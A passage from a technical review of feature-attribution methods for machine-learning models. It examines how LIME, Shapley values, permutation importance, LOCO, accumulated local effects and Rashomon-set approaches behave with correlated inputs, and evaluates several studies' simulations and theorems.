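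Near-copies cause a milder version of the same error. If the perturbed inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the model is $f = x_1$, ridge regression at a strength of 0.1 gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.725 and $x_2$ a coefficient of 0.225. Ridge gave the same weights to a core input and its spurious companion when the label was $x_1$, because the two regressions are identical. Here, though, $f$ does not use $x_2$, so the coefficient on $x_2$ comes entirely from the explanation.

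For tables of data, analysts usually perturb each column separately, which avoids this problem. With enough perturbations, ridge then gives $x_2$ a coefficient of zero and only shrinks that of $x_1$, to 0.909. But, as with marginal values, the perturbed examples include impossible combinations. LIME gives more weight to examples near the original, but these can be impossible too. For example, a child with a licence may be near a child without one.

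A sparse explanation can also fail when the perturbations are independent. Let $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.7x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of one signal in the real data and $x_3$ is something else. The signal has a total weight of 1 and matters more than $x_3$. But the copies vary independently in the perturbations, so each gets its own coefficient of 0.5. A lasso penalty of strength 1.2 lowers every coefficient by 0.6, which removes both copies and leaves only $x_3$ with 0.1. The explanation then omits the most important signal. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the Shapley values of dependent inputs and reporting one score for the group. This would also work here if LIME added up the coefficients before dropping the small ones.

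LIME and Shapley values can also disagree when inputs aren't redundant, because they make different comparisons. In Aas and colleagues' example of a driver's predicted crash risk, Shapley values account for the difference from the average over all drivers, while LIME accounts for the difference from an average over similar drivers.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to a single input. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X')$, where $X'$ follows the chosen baseline distribution. It is linear, in the sense they need, if it handles a sum of one-input functions piece by piece. For $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of input $j$ must be the score that $f_j$ would get on its own. Together these properties fix the score at

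$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}f_j(X'_j).$$

The formula contains the function's value at the example and its average over the baselines, but not its slope near the example. With a baseline of 0 and an example at $x = 1$, three simple functions get the same score:

| Function | Score of $x$ | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | No change |
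| $\min(3x, 2 - x)$ | 1 | Output falls |

An applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher $x$ would help learns nothing from the score.

The theorem applies this to tests that use the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves when an input changes within some neighbourhood of the example. In the worst case over models in the class, such a test is no more likely to return yes when the true answer is yes than when it is no, so it is no better than a random guess. The result covers questions such as whether a model depends on a spurious input and which change would reverse a decision.

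The result requires two conditions. First, the class of models must include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the example with suitable values farther away. Piecewise linear functions such as those in the table are enough, and neural networks can compute them. Second, the baseline distribution must place some weight outside the neighbourhood, because otherwise the model's values there cannot affect the score.

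Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy both properties, so the theorem applies to them. The theorem is about what users can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey misleadingly describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but these methods do meet them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is separate work on rankings of collinear inputs across retrained models.

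The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values when inputs are correlated. For $f = x_1$, the $x_2$ term is zero, but $x_2$ gets a score of 0.45, so the method lacks the linearity the theorem requires. Being exempt from the theorem does not help someone looking for shortcuts, because conditional values cannot distinguish models that agree on the data.

The theorem leaves several ways to learn about a model. If the model is known to be linear, the class is not rich enough for the theorem to apply, and a marginal score of $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ reveals the weight whenever $x_i$ differs from its mean. The theorem also doesn't cover gradients, which are not a complete method but correctly give the effect of a sufficiently small change. As a worst-case result, it proves that misleading models exist within the class, not that ordinary training often produces them, so scores could still be informative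 about many trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. One test of this kind is the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, which counts how often adding a tag changes the prediction. It needs no rule for dividing credit between the tag and the joint, but somebody has to suspect the tag first. Attribution scores, by contrast, are supposed to help people find inputs they had not thought to test.

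## Simulations with known answers

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the labels and can check an attribution score against it, but must first specify what the score should measure. Suppose the label is $y = x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. $x_2$ has no effect on the label and adds no information once $x_1$ is known, but on its own it explains 81% of the label's variance. The rule doesn't determine how much a fitted model relies on $x_2$, because the model may have learned something other than the rule.

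### Shuffling correlated inputs

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, used a linear rule with ten inputs:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

Every input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is either 0 or 0.9, and the other inputs are independent. The coefficients determine the correct ranking, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ should tie with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ and rank below $x_9$. Hooker and Mentch fitted linear regressions, small neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) to datasets of 2,000 examples. They then averaged the permutation-importance rankings over repeated simulations, 50 according to their text and 10 according to a caption.

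With independent inputs, the rankings were right for all three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$. The linear regressions still gave the right order. For least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected score is $2\hat\beta_j^2$ times the variance of the input, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient. The correlation makes no difference to this score because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, including where the shuffled examples land.

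For other models it matters a great deal. At a correlation of 0.9, nearly all examples lie close to the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, but shuffling one input scatters them over the whole square. To show what a forest does there, Hooker and Mentch simplified the rule to $y = x_1$ plus noise, so that $x_2$ had no effect. A decision tree splits the training examples into groups called leaves, and predicts the average label in the leaf where an example falls. Suppose shuffling $x_2$ moves an example from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). No training example lies near that corner, so those in the leaf that covers it come from somewhere along the diagonal. They have low values of both inputs in trees that reach the corner by splitting on $x_1$, and high values of both in trees that reach it by splitting on $x_2$. If half the trees are of each kind, the forest predicts about 0.5 where the rule gives 0.1, and $x_2$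 gets a substantial score.

Although that score is wrong about the rule, it does reflect how the forest behaves. The trees split on $x_2$, a good stand-in for $x_1$ in the training data, and the forest's output changes when $x_2$ changes alone. But the size of the score comes from a region where the training data barely constrain the forest, so another model with the same accuracy could get a very different score.

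Hooker and Mentch give a second reason, besides extrapolation, why the scores of both inputs rose in the ten-input simulation, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal effects. Two inputs that rise and fall together carry a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on one or the other more often. Among 100 neural networks trained on the simplified rule, predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. Squared error penalizes deviations in either direction, so this variation raises the score even if the predictions are right on average.

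In small samples, weaker correlations can also distort the ranking. Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and tried sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In the small samples, correlation made both inputs rank above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. More data removed the effect when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input simulation with different software and found inflated scores only for the forests. Their networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forests, and may have learned the linear rule well enough to extrapolate it. Together, the two results suggest that the inflation depends on how a particular model predicts on inputs unlike its training data, which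 an ordinary accuracy test does not measure.

### Conditional permutation and refitting

Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives that keep the examples close to the data. Conditional permutation replaces an input with a value that is plausible given the others, so a tall person might get a different weight that still suits their height. LOCO deletes the input and refits the model. Permute-and-relearn shuffles the input and then trains a new model with the same number of inputs as the original. A fourth method replaces the input's values as conditional permutation does, then trains a new model on them.

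For linear regression, Hooker and Mentch prove that all four methods give approximately the same score, apart from a factor of 2 for LOCO. The score is proportional to the input's squared coefficient times the variance that remains in the input once the other inputs are known. In simulations with 200 examples, the four methods also ranked the inputs similarly for forests and neural networks. Three of the methods require a new training run for every input, and two require a model of how each input depends on the rest. Hooker and Mentch could calculate that dependence exactly in the simulation, which is rarely possible with real data.

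These methods also change which scores count as correct. For the true ten-input rule at a correlation of 0.9, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate a conditional score of 0.033 for $x_1$. The input $x_3$ has the same coefficient but scores about 0.18, and even $x_7$, with half the coefficient, scores 0.044. Borgonovo and colleagues treat these values as the ground truth, while Hooker and Mentch had compared ordinary permutation scores with the coefficients. A method that scored $x_1$ and $x_3$ equally would match the coefficients but not the conditional scores.

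When two inputs are exact copies, conditional permutation leaves every value unchanged, so both score zero whichever one the model uses. With near-copies, the input the model uses still scores higher, but the difference is small. If the model is $f = x_1$ and the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, $x_1$ scores 0.04 and $x_2$ scores 0, whereas ordinary permutation gives 2 and 0. Hooker and Mentch note that one can correct for this in a linear model by dividing the score by the input's variance given the other inputs.

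Drawing plausible values is the difficult part. An earlier approach by Fisher and colleagues predicts the input from the others, shuffles the prediction errors across examples and adds them back to the predictions, which can produce values outside the input's range. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each input to ranks and the ranks to normally distributed scores, then shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the original data if the converted scores are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula). Their simulated data were built to meet this condition, so the test favours their method. The results were close to the conditional ground truth for linear models and networks, and more variable for forests.

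Real data come with no known answer, but some scores are still implausible. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs to 506 records of Boston house values. The products make the slope for one input depend on the others, so linear regression is no longer protected against extrapolation. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. Their conditional method lowered the score to 0.72. A second method, which replaced the input with a knockoff, an artificial variable built to have the same relations with the other inputs, lowered it only to 54. The gap between two methods meant to solve the same problem suggests that the choice of conditional method can matter as much as the decision to use one.

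SHAP had a similar problem with this regression. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0, it attributed 448 to the tax rate, and the calculation used predictions as low as −1,000. Extrapolation had much less effect on the scores of a forest trained on the same data. For a neural network, ordinary and conditional permutation gave the highest scores to the same inputs, but ordinary permutation scored one of them about 300% higher.

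Conditional permutation becomes slow for large samples, so in *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose a test of whether an analyst needs it. They add a column of random numbers to the data and train a forest. For each shuffled example, they measure the average distance to the training examples in the same leaves. If shuffling an input produces larger distances than shuffling the random column, the forest is probably extrapolating.

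The dependence test was tried on 500 examples with eight inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values were around 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated pair, and the median p-values for the other inputs were above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same angle, which are uncorrelated. It works less well with many inputs, because all the distances then become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 examples, it lost its ability to detect dependence as the number of inputs grew towards 250.

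Another simulation by Foote and Krizanc had two groups of three correlated inputs and two independent inputs. Ordinary permutation ranked the independent inputs last, and conditional permutation ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as the truth. But if the label was the plain sum of the inputs, as in their first simulation, neither ranking is right, because all eight inputs had the same coefficient.

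### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, try to measure the model's own response to an input without moving examples far from the data. They divide the input's range into narrow intervals with about the same number of examples in each. Within an interval, they move each example's value from the lower edge to the upper edge, leave its other inputs alone and record how much the output changes. They average these changes and add the averages up from one end of the range to the other:

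$$g_j(x) = \sum_{k \le k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\bigr].$$

Interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ examples, $x_{i,-j}$ contains the inputs of example $i$ other than input $j$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. The importance of input $j$ is the variance of $g_j$ across the data. For a linear model, this is the squared weight times the variance of the input. With standardised inputs, the model $f = x_1$ therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, however strongly the two are correlated.

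Averaging can hide an interaction. If raising an input increases the output for half the examples and lowers it for the other half, the average change can be zero. Zhu and Apley therefore also link the changes of similar examples in neighbouring intervals into separate paths, and take the variance over all the paths.

One simulation tested local effects on two inputs that were near-copies of each other, using the rule $y = x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. The two terms have standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.30, so the inputs should get almost equal scores. Across 100 neural networks, each trained on a new sample of 200 examples, the square roots of the importance scores from local effects averaged 0.29 for $x_1$ and 0.31 for $x_2$. Marginal Shapley values had similar averages, 0.30 and 0.33, but varied much more between networks. Their most lopsided result was 0.689 for $x_1$ and 0.005 for $x_2$,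 compared with 0.202 and 0.379 for local effects.

Zhu and Apley attribute the greater variation to extrapolation. Some of it may instead reflect real differences between the networks, because networks trained on nearly identical inputs can differ in which one they rely on. They say their goal is to explain the fitted function, but their test compares the scores with the rule that generated the data, so it cannot show whether the network with scores of 0.689 and 0.005 relied almost entirely on $x_1$.

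A second simulation had 10,000 examples and four inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The first three inputs had equal effects on their own, $x_1$ and $x_2$ also interacted, and $x_4$ had no effect. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ should therefore be about equal and higher than that of $x_3$. For a neural network, all the methods found this pattern. For a random forest with similar accuracy, only the local effects did:

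| Score for the forest (square root) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated local effects, linked paths | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Permutation importance | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

On a laptop, the method took two to three seconds per input, compared with ten seconds to a minute for permutation importance and 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values.

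Small steps alone do not make a good score. Borgonovo and colleagues built an index that squares the change within each interval and averages the squares, without adding up the changes first. In the ten-input simulation, both its values and its ranking were far from their ground truth. The index also depends on the grid. For a linear model with intervals of equal width, doubling the number of intervals halves every change and reduces the index to a quarter. Another of their indices, which divides each change by the interval's width before squaring, gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same rank as $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. This agrees with the coefficients but not with the conditional ground truth.

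If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, changing one of them even slightly moves the point off the line $x_1 = x_2$, where all the data lie. Accumulated local effects, like integrated gradients, then depend on how the model behaves just off that line.

### Sharing out a common signal

LOCO gives low scores to correlated inputs, which some researchers see as a defect. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) say in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that this depends on the purpose. They prove that, for squared error, LOCO equals half the conditional permutation score if both use the best possible predictions. In that case, both measure how much an input adds to what the others already provide. This is useful for deciding which inputs to collect, but not for finding out which inputs carry the signal.

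If the rule is $y = x_1$ and the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the best prediction without $x_1$ is $0.8x_2$, which leaves an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Without $x_2$, the error remains zero. The LOCO scores are therefore 0.36 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. They leave the other 0.64 of the label's variance unassigned because either input could supply it.

Disentangled Feature Importance assigns that part too. It first converts the inputs into independent variables, then scores those variables and passes the scores back to the inputs. For two Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.8, the conversion is

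$$x_1 = 0.894\,z_1 + 0.447\,z_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.447\,z_1 + 0.894\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent with variance 1. The label equals $x_1$, so $z_1$ accounts for $0.894^2 = 0.8$ of its variance and $z_2$ for 0.2. Each input then receives a share of these scores in proportion to its own squared coefficients:

$$\phi_1 = 0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.68, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.2 \cdot 0.8 + 0.8 \cdot 0.2 = 0.32.$$

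For Gaussian inputs and a linear rule, this matches a decomposition of explained variance that Genizi published in 1993. With two inputs, adding them one at a time and averaging over both orders gives the same numbers. If $x_1$ comes first, it explains all the variance and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it explains 0.64 of the variance and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.36. The averages are 0.68 for $x_1$ and 0.32 for $x_2$.

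Both pairs of numbers are correct. A clinic that already measures $x_1$ gains nothing by also measuring $x_2$, so LOCO is right to give $x_2$ a score of zero. But $x_2$ carries much of the signal, and a researcher looking for everything related to the label would want to find it. Neither method measures how much a model relies on an input. Du and colleagues define their scores from the true relation between inputs and label, and use a fitted model only to estimate that relation. The model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, so a score of 0.32 would mislead an auditor who read it as evidence that the model uses $x_2$.

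In their main linear simulation, the label was $5x_1$ plus noise, and eight further inputs had no effect. The coefficient of 5 multiplies the scores by 25, so at a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, their theoretical LOCO scores are 9 and 0, and their disentangled scores are 17 and 8. With random forests and 2,000 examples, the LOCO score of $x_1$ fell as the theory predicts. The disentangled score and a Shapley score were both at least 16 for $x_1$, and both were also above zero for $x_2$.

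Du and colleagues report that their method recovered the correct ranking in a more complicated simulation with interactions. They had calculated that ranking from their own definition of importance, so the result confirms that they can estimate importance as they define it, but doesn't show that users should want that definition.

The scores also depend on how one constructs the independent variables. Du and colleagues give an example with exact copies in which the first independent variable is the shared signal itself, and each copy gets credit for all of the predictable variance. Their default conversion, without the smoothing they usually add, would give each copy credit for half of it. Both constructions give the copies equal credit whatever weights the model has, so neither shows which copy the model uses.

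### Suppressors

Unlike the disputed inputs so far, a suppressor is unrelated to the label, but the best model still needs it. In the earlier example, $x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$ and $y = s$. Suppose $s$ and $d$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $x_1$ is like a microphone that picks up speech and background noise, and $x_2$ is like a second microphone that picks up only the noise. The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$.

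The table gives the scores of the two inputs. The local scores explain an example with $s = 1$ and $d = -1$, so $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with the label | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 2 | 1 |
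| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disentangled Feature Importance | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only the correlation gives $x_2$ no credit. Marginal Shapley values attribute the whole prediction to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is at its average in this example and the output of 1 comes entirely from subtracting −1. Conditional Shapley values and LOCO also give $x_2$ credit, so restricting a method to realistic examples does not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues regard such credit as a failure because people take a high score to mean that an input is related to the label. A doctor, for example, might conclude that $x_2$ is a sign of the disease.

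One can reply that the model does use $x_2$. Zhu and Apley, who don't discuss suppressors, want a score to describe how each input affects the predictions mathematically, and by that standard a score of zero would be wrong. An engineer would also want to know about the dependence in advance, because if the second microphone fails and always reads zero, the model outputs $s + d$ and its squared error rises from 0 to 1.

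The reply is convincing for questions about the model, and the LOCO score of 0.5 shows that $x_2$ also adds information about the label once $x_1$ is known. But this doesn't justify the doctor's conclusion. An analyst can prevent the misunderstanding by reporting each input's association with the label next to its attribution score. Here, zero association and a large score would suggest that the model uses $x_2$ to correct another input.

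### Many correlated inputs

Most of these simulations have ten inputs or fewer, with only one group of correlated inputs. *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on a blog for Bank of England staff, uses simulated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. In one version, the inputs were independent. In the other, most correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, and a few were stronger, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. The label was a linear combination of the inputs plus noise. They fitted linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting (a sequence of trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and a neural network. To each model they applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one input.

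Over 500 runs, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each method's ranking with the ranking of the true coefficients. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In a ranking of ten inputs, it falls to about 0.82 if the top input drops to sixth place and the five below it each move up by one. The rank correlation was close to 1 when the inputs were independent. When they were correlated, its median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

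Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the attribution methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they compare the attributions with what drives the label, and a forest that splits on a correlated substitute for one of the rule's inputs does behave differently from the rule. They also test linear regression, and Hooker and Mentch's theorem shows that its permutation scores depend only on the fitted coefficients and the variances of the inputs. With 50,000 rows, those coefficients should be close to the true ones unless the noise is large or some inputs are nearly redundant. Cickovic and Serafino do not say how large the noise was or how far apart the coefficients were, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the attribution methods and how much from the fitted models.

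Maps and satellite images are harder still, since neighbouring grid cells often have nearly the same value. Geoscientists have built benchmarks for such data by giving each cell its own known function and adding up the results to get the label. The right attribution for a cell is the output of its function. When the cells are strongly correlated, networks can predict the label very well from different combinations of cells, so a mismatch with the known answer can come from the attribution method or from what the network has learned. Adding up the attribution scores over patches of neighbouring cells brings them closer to the known answer, because it no longer matters which cell within a patch the network used.

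Cickovic and Serafino likewise suggest grouping related inputs, for example into measures of credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score per group. They add that few machine-learning projects do this, and that defining sensible groups can itself become a research task when many inputs are correlated.

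## Retraining studies

With real data, researchers usually don't know the rule behind the labels, but they can train the same kind of model again and check whether the attribution scores change.

The top-ranked input can change often when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports on a simulated lender with 10,000 loan applications and eight inputs. Five of the inputs were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, with a correlation of 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection differed across 25 boosted-tree models.

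### Three sources of change

Two runs can give different rankings because the fitted model differs, because the training data differ, or because the explainer itself draws random samples.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separate the effects of the fitted model and the explainer by giving training and the explainer their own random seeds and varying one at a time. One of the explainers is Kernel SHAP, which fills in missing inputs from a sample of 100 background examples. In one test, a transformer network predicted serious delinquency from ten facts about a borrower. With the model and borrower fixed, two runs with different explainer seeds disagreed about the top-ranked input in 42.9% of comparisons. The calculation covered all 1,024 subsets of the inputs, so the choice of background examples is the likely cause. A method that picks more representative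 examples lowered the figure to 32.0%.

On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people each, the same explainer gave much more consistent results, and the top-ranked input stayed first in 96–97% of runs. Retraining the model on these small datasets generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new background sample did. The background sample had the larger effect on the two datasets with about 45,000 records.

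Using a larger background sample takes more computation but can reduce explainer noise. Summarising the background by clustering also makes runs agree, but Hwang and colleagues found that the result can consistently differ from the intended one. On the delinquency data, the top three inputs differed from those of a full-background calculation by more than a reference level in 78–90% of comparisons.

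Explainer noise also matters less for global rankings, which average over many examples. *The Attribution Impossibility* tests this on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 tumour samples. It counts a pair of inputs as unstable if their order changes more than 10% of the time. When Kernel SHAP was rerun on one neural network, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable with 50 background examples and 4% with 200. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% were unstable.

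In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) produced a model with each of seven seeds on each of seven simulated datasets, which had groups of inputs with a correlation of 0.9. The model seed accounted for 40.6% of the variation in importance scores, the data for 37.6%, and interaction and noise for the rest. Each model was the best of 30 with different settings, such as tree depth, so the 40.6% includes the effect of changes in settings as well as chance.

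For boosted trees, the effects of the model and the data are hard to separate. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, uses its seed mainly to choose which rows and columns each tree sees. When the researchers turned this subsampling off and kept the data fixed, all 50 models they trained on the breast cancer data gave identical rankings. With subsampling on, 67 pairs of inputs were unstable, compared with 45 when subsampling was off but each model was trained on a different 80% of the rows.

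### The range of importance among equally good models

Retraining finds only the models that a training method tends to produce. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici consider all the models in a Rashomon set, a set of models that predict almost equally well. They compute each model's reliance on an input, which is essentially the input's permutation importance, and report the lowest and highest values in the set. They call this range model class reliance.

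When two inputs are copies of one signal, models that predict equally well can rely on the first copy entirely or not at all. Every model with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ predicts perfectly, and the permutation importance of the first copy is $2w_1^2$. If the class contains only models with $w_1^2 + w_2^2 \le 1$, then $w_1$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the score can be anything from 0 to 2, where 2 means that the whole prediction depends on the first copy. Without the limit on the weights, the score has no upper limit. For example, the weights (3, −2) give a score of 18.

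Near-copies narrow the range, but slowly. Let the label be $y = x_1$, let $x_2$ have a correlation of $\rho$ with $x_1$, and include every linear model whose squared error is at most $\epsilon$. The possible weights are then

$$w_1 = 1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \rho^2}}, \qquad w_2 = 0 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

For an error of at most 1% of the label's variance, this gives:

| Correlation | Range of weights on $x_1$ | Range of weights on $x_2$ |
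|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 to 1.23 | −0.23 to 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 to 1.71 | −0.71 to 0.71 |
| 0.995 | 0 to 2.00 | −1.00 to 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.995, the set includes a model that ignores $x_1$ altogether, although $x_1$ is the label.

A range shows only the extremes, and it comes from one dataset. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, which Donnelly, Katta and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses both limitations. The analyst first draws many new datasets by resampling the original one with replacement. For each of them, an algorithm lists every model in the Rashomon set, which is feasible for small decision trees. The analyst then computes the importance of input $j$ in each model, finds the share of models in which it is at most $k$, and averages that share over the $B$ datasets:

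$$F_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\bigl|\{f \in R_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}\bigr|}{|R_b|},$$

where $R_b$ is the Rashomon set for dataset $b$. Repeating this for every $k$ gives a full distribution of importance scores.

Suppose we count every split of the weight between the two copies, from 0 to 1, equally. Half of the models then give the first copy a score below 0.5, the average score is 0.67, and the second copy has exactly the same distribution. This correctly shows that the data do not favour either copy. But training doesn't pick models from the set at random. Ridge with a weak penalty splits the weight evenly, so its scores would be close to 0.5 in every run, however wide the set is.

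### The first split in boosted trees

When several correlated inputs would work almost equally well in a boosted model, small chance differences determine which one the first tree splits on. Caraker and colleagues argue that the error left after this split makes later trees more likely to split on the same input. They call the resulting concentration of importance on that input first-mover bias.

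Their most direct evidence comes from simulated groups of five inputs with equal effects and a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the leading input's share of its group's importance grew steadily with the number of trees. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions.

Their algebra for the mechanism is less convincing. It replaces trees with linear steps. Each step picks the input with the largest squared covariance with the remaining error, and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the least-squares fit on that input. In their example, the label is $x_1$ plus noise. After a first step on $x_1$, the squared covariance of $x_1$ with the remaining error is $1/\rho^2$ times that of $x_2$, or 1.23 times at a correlation of 0.9. But the ratio was already $1/\rho^2$ before that step, because the label depends on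 $x_1$.

When both inputs matter equally, with $y = x_1 + x_2$, a first step on $x_1$ leaves an error $r$ with

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, r) = (1 + \rho)(1 - \eta), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_2, r) = (1 + \rho)(1 - \eta\rho).$$

The second covariance is larger, so the next step picks $x_2$. Linear boosting therefore alternates between the inputs instead of reinforcing its first choice, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the concentration in real models to threshold splits, trees with several levels, and the random choice of columns for each tree. Their experiment is stronger evidence for the effect than for any one of these causes.

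Exact copies of an input are a special case, because both copies always give the same improvement and the software has to break the tie. A program that always picks the first column would assign all the importance to that column in every run. The ranking of the two copies would then be stable, but it would depend only on column order.

### Averaging over retrained models

If chance determines which correlated input a model relies on most, averaging over independently trained models should cancel much of the effect. Caraker and colleagues test two ways to do this. The simpler method trains 30 models that differ only in their seeds and averages their SHAP values. The other, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 models with random settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, selects up to 30 with dissimilar importance scores, and averages their SHAP values.

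Each method ran 50 times, and stability was the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from pairs of runs. The simulated data had ten groups of five inputs and was redrawn for each run, while the breast cancer data stayed the same and only the models changed.

| Method | Simulation, correlation 0 | Simulation, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
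| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | – |
| Average over seeds | 0.975 | about 0.977 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

The simulated differences look small because rank correlation over 50 inputs is barely affected by the order within a group. If two runs ranked the ten groups identically but shuffled the five inputs randomly within each group, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.990. All the scores in the simulation are below that, so inputs from different groups must also have changed places. The overlap between two runs' top five inputs shows the differences more clearly. With inputs correlated at 0.9, it was about 0.55 for the best tuned model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for the average over seeds.

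Caraker and colleagues treat the very large model's poor result as strong evidence for first-mover bias, because it had as many trees as DASH but built them in sequence. However, some of the model's instability may come from a poor fit. It was the least stable method even when the inputs were uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 0.9 its typical error was 0.733, compared with 0.613 for the best tuned model.

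The breast cancer dataset has 21 pairs of measurements with correlations above 0.9, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the same nuclei. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 did not improve stability, which was 0.339 with 200. Part of the instability probably comes from the search over settings, since the selected model can have a different tree depth or learning rate each time.

Seed averaging matched DASH in the linear simulation, so independence between the models seems to matter more than how one selects them. DASH did better on the breast cancer data and in a non-linear simulation at a correlation of 0.9, where its stability was 0.887, compared with 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.811 for the best tuned model.

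When two inputs are almost equally important, getting a stable order can require averaging over many models. For the largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer data, *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that the order changed 45% of the time with single models, 30% with averages of 25 and never with averages of 50. The last figure is not good evidence of convergence, because the researchers trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. According to their formula, reducing the rate to 5% takes about 120 models.

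### A theorem about rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility*, which the same three researchers published in May 2026, turns the problem into a theorem. It asks for a ranking with three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance score.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
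- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of inputs, with no ties.

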